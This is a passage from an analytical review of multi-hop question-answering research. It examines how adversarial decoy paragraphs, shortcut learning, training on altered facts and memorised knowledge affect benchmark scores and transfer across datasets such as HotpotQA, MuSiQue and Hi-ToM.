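The faint features resemble shortcuts, but the proof doesn't apply to decoy documents. AddDoc leaves both supporting paragraphs in the context, so a model that connects them can find the answer with or without decoys, and the data doesn't force a trade-off between the two tests. The proof's adversary also makes the most damaging small change to each input, whereas AddDoc adds whole paragraphs without any knowledge of the model.

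*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the adversary in this example does not produce proper adversarial examples. In a two-feature version, the altered input can look far more like the other class than its own, so the original label may no longer be right. The paper acknowledges that this objection depends on the definition of an adversarial example. In multi-hop questions, the equivalent would be a decoy that makes the fake answer valid.

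Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) show in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that extra training examples can lower accuracy on the original test set even when a perfect model exists and every extra example has the right label. In a simple case of their argument, an output depends on two inputs with true weights of 4 and 0. The original data doesn't constrain either weight, and the learning method always picks the smallest weights that fit, so it sets both to 0.

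An extra example then sets both inputs to 1 and gives the correct output, 4. The smallest weights that fit are now 2 and 2. The error in the first weight has fallen from 4 to 2, but the error in the second has risen from 0 to 2. If the variance of the second input is more than three times that of the first, the average squared error on ordinary data goes up. This happens even though the extra example is correct, because the learning method picks the smallest weights that fit, which are not the true weights.

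This is closer to the situation with AddDoc, where the original answer also stays correct after the change. It shows that a lower original score does not prove that the decoys were faulty or that reasoning conflicts with accuracy. But the proof is about linear regression, and it does not estimate how much the score would drop for a language model reading ten paragraphs.

The two groups also found different effects from adding training data. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could raise ordinary accuracy when there were few training images, most clearly with handwritten digits, but lowered it when there were many. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, shrank as the training set grew. These results give no clear prediction for larger multi-hop datasets.

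Raghunathan and colleagues also tested a remedy called robust self-training. A normally trained model labels extra images, and the robust model is trained to match those labels while resisting small changes to the images. They proved that this removes the loss of ordinary accuracy in their regression setting, and on CIFAR-10 it improved both ordinary and robust accuracy compared with adversarial training alone. A similar method for multi-hop questions could train on a normal model's answers to extra questions, although it would also copy that model's mistakes.

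### Whether losing shortcut points is a loss

The loss matters to someone whose questions and documents resemble the test set. In the invented example where p is 0.8, the model that always reasons answers 66 fewer questions per thousand correctly, so such a user has no reason to prefer it if they only need the answers. People take shortcuts too, and graduate students in Min and colleagues' study still scored 82 F1 with one supporting paragraph missing.

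Some shortcuts are sound reasoning under HotpotQA's rules. If the answer to the *Kiss and Tell* question has to be in the ten paragraphs, a reader can use elimination to pick the only actress with a government position.

The argument against counting the loss is that few users have this guarantee. A search system may miss Shirley Temple's page and return one about another actress who became an ambassador. The same shortcut would then produce a wrong answer, and the model might be just as confident in it. The lost points are also a poor measure of reasoning, which HotpotQA was meant to test, so a researcher who wants to know whether a fix improved reasoning should not count them against it.

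Which model is better for a user depends on how often their documents contain a plausible decoy. If decoys accompany a share m of the questions in the invented case, the shortcut model scores 70.6 − 22.5m percent, while the model that always reasons stays at 64%. The shortcut model does better as long as m is below about 29%. Real decoys may be more or less misleading than this, so users would have to estimate the threshold from their own documents.

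## Whether the gains carry over to other datasets and to large language models

A user who picks a retrained model because their documents contain decoys is assuming that those decoys resemble the ones in its training data, which may not be true. Training DFGN on Ding and colleagues' decoy sentences helped it much less against AddDoc's paragraphs than against Jia and Liang's sentences. Min and colleagues' single-paragraph BERT cannot connect paragraphs, yet it also improved on harder distractors after retraining, so a better score on a familiar kind of decoy is weak evidence of multi-hop reasoning. Improvement on decoys or datasets that the training did not include would be stronger evidence.

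### From one kind of decoy to another

The decoys that misled the models of 2019 do not seem to mislead large language models. Bhuiya and colleagues tested three open models on 2,000 AddDoc questions, and none of their scores fell. The same models lost 12 to 20 points on Plausible Distractors, where the added paragraphs form a complete false chain. The table gives F1 scores, which differ between the two tests even without decoys because the questions and prompts differ.

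| Model | AddDoc test, no decoys | AddDoc test, with decoys | Plausible Distractors, no decoys | Plausible Distractors, with decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 50.3 | 51.7 | 45.8 | 33.8 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 58.0 | 58.0 | 68.1 | 48.4 |
| Llama-2-70B | 53.9 | 54.6 | 67.7 | 53.2 |

They also fine-tuned Longformer on the ordinary HotpotQA training set, and its F1 fell from 82.1 to 62.2 when the false chains were present. As in Jiang and Bansal's test with eight decoys, the drop was larger with more false text, about 15 points with two false paragraphs and 34 with four.

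The language models and Longformer seem to have different weaknesses. In one version of the test, every false paragraph imitated the second hop, which supplies the answer, so there was no false chain to follow. The language models' scores fell four to eight points less on this version than on the test as a whole, while Longformer's fell almost four points more. This fits the idea that ordinary fine-tuning on HotpotQA teaches a model to look for something resembling the answer sentence, which AddDoc exploits. The gap for Longformer is small, so the contrast is only suggestive. But if a language model already handles AddDoc's decoys, the 2019 gains give little reason to expect that training it on those decoys would help.

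Bhuiya and colleagues suggest adding their decoys to training data, but none of the models they tested had been trained on them. The results therefore show how much the decoys hurt performance, but not whether training on them would fix this or how much it would lower scores on ordinary HotpotQA.

### From one dataset to another

Trivedi and colleagues compared MuSiQue with HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, but they trained and tested each model on a single dataset. Their scores therefore don't show whether a model trained on MuSiQue would answer HotpotQA questions better or worse. MuSiQue seems like a good dataset for testing transfer, because its filter removed many questions with shortcuts.

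The obvious experiment is to train one model on each of the three datasets and test every model on all three. If MuSiQue teaches a model to connect facts, the MuSiQue model should hold up better on HotpotQA than the HotpotQA model does on MuSiQue. But a drop on HotpotQA would be hard to interpret. MuSiQue consists of chains, so a model trained only on it gets no practice with HotpotQA's comparison questions. It would also lose points wherever it did not use a shortcut that works on HotpotQA. Scoring bridge and comparison questions separately would deal with the first problem, and adding decoys to the HotpotQA questions would help with the second.

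The best evidence of transfer from specially built data comes from a related task. *Teaching Broad Reasoning Skills for Multi-Step QA by Generating Hard Contexts* (2022) introduced TeaBReaC, a dataset that models train on before the usual fine-tuning on the target dataset. It is built from real multi-step questions in six existing datasets. Each question comes with a decomposition, a list of the simple steps that lead to the answer. A program uses this list to write an artificial context in which the usual shortcuts should fail.

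With ordinary language models, this raised F1 on the original test sets by 4 to 7 points for DROP, whose questions require counting and arithmetic over a passage, and by 10 to 13 points for TAT-QA, whose questions are about financial tables and text. On contrast sets, where small changes to a question or passage alter the right answer, the gain was 5 to 8 points. Both kinds of score rose, which is a counterexample to the idea that making models resist shortcuts must lower their scores on standard tests.

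It is a less direct counterexample for multi-hop questions. The paper does not test HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA or MuSiQue, and it warns that similar gains may not follow there. The extra stage also trains the model on many more multi-step questions, which could help even if the contexts were easy. Crediting the hard contexts would require comparing this model with one trained on the same questions in easy contexts.

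The order of training may explain part of the result. Liu and colleagues trained their models on ordinary data first and challenge examples last, and for some challenge sets the score on the original test set fell. TeaBReaC reverses this order, so the model finishes on ordinary data and may unlearn habits that suit only the artificial contexts. It could also relearn the ordinary dataset's shortcuts at this stage, but the gains on the contrast sets suggest that it keeps at least some of what it learned earlier.

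### Fine-tuning language models on four-hop questions

Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning can change how a language model handles distractors, as well as how often it answers correctly. Pan and colleagues describe experiments in which language models faced with distractors at first guessed plausible-looking answers. After fine-tuning, they looked up the connecting entity and used it to find the answer. But the survey also reports that models learning to combine facts first memorized their training examples, then generalized to new examples of the same kind, and only later to different kinds, and that they continued to have trouble with the second hop. A model could therefore do well on the original test set long before its skill transfers to other datasets.

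Few training studies on large language models report everything needed to check whether the gains carry over to other datasets. Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026) did test transfer in *Omanic*, using OmanicSynth, a training set of 10,296 machine-written four-hop questions.

The researchers started from two-hop MuSiQue questions, looked up further facts about the answers in a database built from Wikipedia, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write additional hops. At least one hop in every question involves numbers. They then ran four small language models on the questions and discarded any that two or more models answered correctly. The test set is a separate group of 967 questions that human annotators checked and corrected.

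One question is which political party in the country of the author of *Candida* was founded N years before 1968, where N is the number of ways to choose a committee of three from seven people. The author is Bernard Shaw, the country is Ireland, N is 35 and the party is Fine Gael. The model gets no documents, so it has to recall the facts. In the multiple-choice version, the options are Fine Gael, the Labour Party, Fianna Fáil and Sinn Féin.

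All four answer options are Irish parties, so a model can skip the hops about Shaw and Ireland and use only the arithmetic and the founding dates. The annotator guidelines encourage option sets like this by giving the highest rating to wrong options from the same category as the right one. Such options are harder to rule out, but they can reveal what the earlier hops were meant to establish.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers in both formats. In the rows marked "step by step", the model had no OmanicSynth training and was prompted to write out its reasoning.

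| Model | Multiple choice | Open answer (EM) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 25.65 | 9.26 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 53.62 | 10.97 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned, then reinforcement learning | 53.77 | 11.79 |
| Qwen3-8B, step by step | 56.44 | 21.76 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 40.04 | 11.77 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B, fine-tuned | 57.55 | 19.42 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B, step by step | 59.57 | 31.33 |

Fine-tuning more than doubled Qwen3-8B's multiple-choice score, which had been at the level of chance, but added less than two points when the model had to write its own answer. Half of the training examples also required a written answer, so lack of practice does not explain the difference. The model may have learned how to choose among options of this kind, or it may have learned to reason better but still lacked the facts needed to name an answer. Asking the model to reason step by step, without fine-tuning, worked better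 than fine-tuning in both formats.

Gu and colleagues argue that training taught the model to use earlier hops, rather than teaching it new facts. They gave the original and fine-tuned models the correct answers to earlier hops and measured how widely each model spread its probability over possible answers to the next hop. As they supplied more correct answers, the original model became less certain and the fine-tuned model more certain. This fits their explanation, but a model can also become more certain by relying on a shortcut, and greater certainty does not show that its answers are more accurate.

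Fine-tuning on OmanicSynth also raised scores on six outside benchmarks by an average of 7.41 points. Those the paper names test logical reasoning and mathematics, where practice with the numerical hops could help directly, and do not include HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA or MuSiQue. The study therefore provides evidence of transfer, but it does not show whether the training lowers scores on the original test set, the comparison used for the earlier fixes, or whether the model relies less on shortcuts.

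### Learning from answers to the separate hops

Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, used the separate hops differently, to let a model produce its own training answers. One of their questions was "In what year did the person who issued the Royal Proclamation of 1763 die?" The model first answered who issued it (King George III), then when King George III died (1820). The researchers then trained the model to answer the full question with 1820 in one step.

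The experiment used Qwen3.5 models of 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters. Each model first trained on 1,024 single-hop questions with correct answers. It then went through three rounds of labeling and training, each with 512 questions, which were two-hop in the first round, three-hop in the second and four-hop in the third. A filter rejected answers that were too long or did not appear in the passages or the question, but it never compared answers with the reference answers.

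The table gives EM on MuSiQue's development questions for the smallest and largest models. For the last column, each model was trained only on single-hop questions and received the hops separately at test time.

| Model | Hops | Before the three rounds | After the three rounds | Before, one hop at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 2 | 22.4 | 33.8 | 50.5 |
| 2B | 3 | 24.0 | 32.4 | 48.9 |
| 2B | 4 | 21.4 | 30.4 | 36.8 |
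| 9B | 2 | 43.1 | 59.2 | 63.4 |
| 9B | 3 | 39.2 | 50.3 | 55.7 |
| 9B | 4 | 38.3 | 51.5 | 43.9 |

The gains are large, and they do not come only from training on more questions. The models improved much less when they labeled the same questions by answering them in one step. After three rounds, the 9B model scored 17.1 points higher when trained on composed answers than when trained on one-step answers. Accuracy on four-hop questions also rose in the first two rounds, before the models had trained on any, so some of the improvement carried over to longer chains.

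These scores are from the original set, and the experiment reports no matching scores on altered contexts. The method also does nothing to discourage shortcuts. The model is trained to produce the composed answer, but its input is still the ordinary question and passages, and training rewards that answer however the model reaches it.

The training answers suggest that this matters. For the 9B model, 70.5% of the answers to four-hop training questions were right. But in 36.8% of all cases, which is more than half of the right answers, at least one step differed from the annotated one. Differences in wording explain some of this, because the researchers accepted alternative wordings for the whole question but not for the steps. That could account for up to about ten of the 36.8 points at the final step, and for an unknown amount at the earlier ones. The rest probably includes chains that went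 wrong and recovered, since the model sees the original question and all the passages again at the final step and can find the answer without using the earlier steps.

The four-hop result for the 9B model could have the same explanation. After training, the model answered 51.5% of these questions correctly in one step, compared with 43.9% before training, when it worked through every hop. Skipping to the last hop helps most on long chains. But the comparison is also between two versions of the model, and the trained one may be better at each hop.

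Shin and colleagues tested the limits of transfer more directly on another task, in which a model writes a chain of text-processing commands from a description. The model learned 119 commands individually, but 30 of them never appeared in the chains it trained on. On chains of two to six commands, it was right 88% of the time when every command had appeared in training chains, 73% when one had not, and 46% when none had. It could still write the excluded commands correctly on their own, so its ability to combine commands was partly general and partly dependent on which ones it had practiced combining. If multi-hop training works the same way, gains would be smaller on datasets that connect unfamiliar kinds of facts.

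### When the training data contains shortcuts

Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, tested transfer in the opposite direction, by training on data with known shortcuts. They studied theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want, where questions can be nested, such as where Nathan thinks Emma thinks Jack thinks the beans are. The researchers first checked eight datasets for shortcuts and found them in four. They asked a language model to suggest simple rules, turned these into programs and counted a rule as a shortcut if it beat guessing by at least 20 percentage points. They also checked whether features such as the length of an option predicted the right answer.

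They then trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 on ExploreToM, one of the four datasets, and tested them on it and on Hi-ToM. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Training on ExploreToM | 3B, ExploreToM | 3B, Hi-ToM | 7B, ExploreToM | 7B, Hi-ToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5 | 38.5 | 62.0 | 43.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 96.4 | 32.5 | 95.8 | 34.2 |
| Reinforcement learning with written reasoning | 93.2 | 31.3 | 94.3 | 35.3 |
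| Reinforcement learning without it | 95.8 | 32.0 | 96.1 | 34.0 |

Every method brought the models above 93% on ExploreToM but lowered their Hi-ToM scores by 6 to 10 points, so the ExploreToM results alone would be misleading. Reinforcement learning did not help, even when the model had to write out its reasoning. It rewarded the right answer and the right format, both of which a model can produce by using a shortcut.

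Zhong and colleagues blame the shortcuts for the lower scores on Hi-ToM. They may be right, but they did not train on a version of ExploreToM with the shortcuts removed, so some other difference between the datasets might have lowered the scores. Hi-ToM is also a poor test of reasoning, since it has the worst shortcut of the eight datasets. The answer is usually where the object was when the first person named in the question left the scene, and this rule alone scores 95%, so a model could do well without any theory of mind. The lower scores therefore show that the habits learned on ExploreToM did not transfer, but they do not measure how well the models could reason.

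Other results support their explanation. A language model that graded the written reasoning gave the trained models lower marks than the untrained ones. Zhong and colleagues also report that reinforcement learning with written reasoning improved performance on unfamiliar datasets when the training data had passed their checks. On one of those cleaner datasets, OpenToM, it beat supervised fine-tuning by 6 points for the 7B model, but on ExploreToM it came last. The differences on ExploreToM are under two points, though, so I would give the reversed order little weight. The comparison between model sizes is more informative. The larger model had almost no advantage on ExploreToM but led by about six points on OpenToM with either method.

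It is risky to choose a training method for multi-hop question answering by its score on the original test set. If most of the questions have a shortcut, a method that is better at teaching models to connect facts might score no higher there, or even slightly lower.

### Remembered facts as another route to the answer

Models from 2019 to 2022 found most of their shortcuts in the text. Large language models can also skip a hop by recalling the fact from memory, which Tao and colleagues suspected when models still answered correctly with evidence removed. Training on altered facts may therefore change both how a model connects facts and how much it relies on the text over its memory.

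Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026), in *CRiT-QA*, built a test that separates some of these effects. They kept the wording of MuSiQue questions but replaced each answer along the chain with an invented one and had a language model rewrite the supporting paragraphs to match. They then added false chains, one starting at each hop, that lead to wrong answers of the same type. The table shows EM as the context changes.

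| Context | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemini-2.5-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original supporting paragraphs | 34.96 | 59.08 |
| Paragraphs rewritten with invented facts | 24.77 | 50.86 |
| Rewritten paragraphs and false chains | 19.30 | 47.74 |
| No context | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Gemini's full-test score is 44.27 in the paper's main comparison instead of 47.74, but most of the drop still came from changing the facts, before any decoy was added to the context.

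Those eight to ten points may overstate how much of the original score came from memory. The questions still name real people and things, so the model has to answer from text that contradicts what it learned in training. When Tao and colleagues rebuilt questions, they changed the names in the question as well as in the text, and accuracy with the full context hardly fell until they added competing paths. The models and contexts were different, but the comparison suggests that some of the drop in *CRiT-QA* comes from this conflict. Mistakes in the automatic rewriting could also contribute.

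The false chains lowered the scores by only another three to five points, much less than Tao and colleagues' competing paths did for earlier models. One likely reason is that Yun and colleagues deliberately gave their false chains relations that differ in meaning from the correct ones. Tao and colleagues used similar relations, such as nephew instead of son, so a model that matches relations only loosely is more likely to follow the wrong path.

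Yun and colleagues present their dataset as a diagnostic test and report scores for existing models, which is common in this area. Tao and colleagues note that work with adversarial distractors typically reports how far accuracy falls when the evidence changes. These figures compare results on two tests rather than two ways of training, so they don't show whether a training-data fix lowers accuracy on the original test set.

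Even a study that trained on such data and reported both scores could be misleading. Suppose a language model remembers the answers to 400 of 1,000 test questions and can work out any answer from the text 80% of the time. If it uses its memory whenever it can, it gets those 400 right and works out 480 of the other 600 from the text, scoring 88%. If training on altered facts then teaches it to rely only on the text, its score on the original test falls to 80%, even though it is no worse at working out answers from the text.

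On a version of the test with altered facts, the same training raises the model's score from 48% to 80% without making it any better at connecting facts. Before the training, the model gives outdated answers to the 400 questions it remembers and gets 480 of the other 600 right. Judged only by the 32-point gain on this version and the 8-point loss on the original test, the training would look like a great success.

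Jiang and Bansal's models had memorized few facts, so forgetting is unlikely to explain their small drops. A similar drop in a current language model could come from losing shortcuts in the text, forgetting facts, or both. Researchers could separate these causes by comparing the ordinary and retrained models on questions about invented people and things, with and without decoys, since memorized facts would help neither model there. If the retrained model scored lower than the ordinary one on the original test but not on the new questions without decoys, forgetting would probably be the cause.
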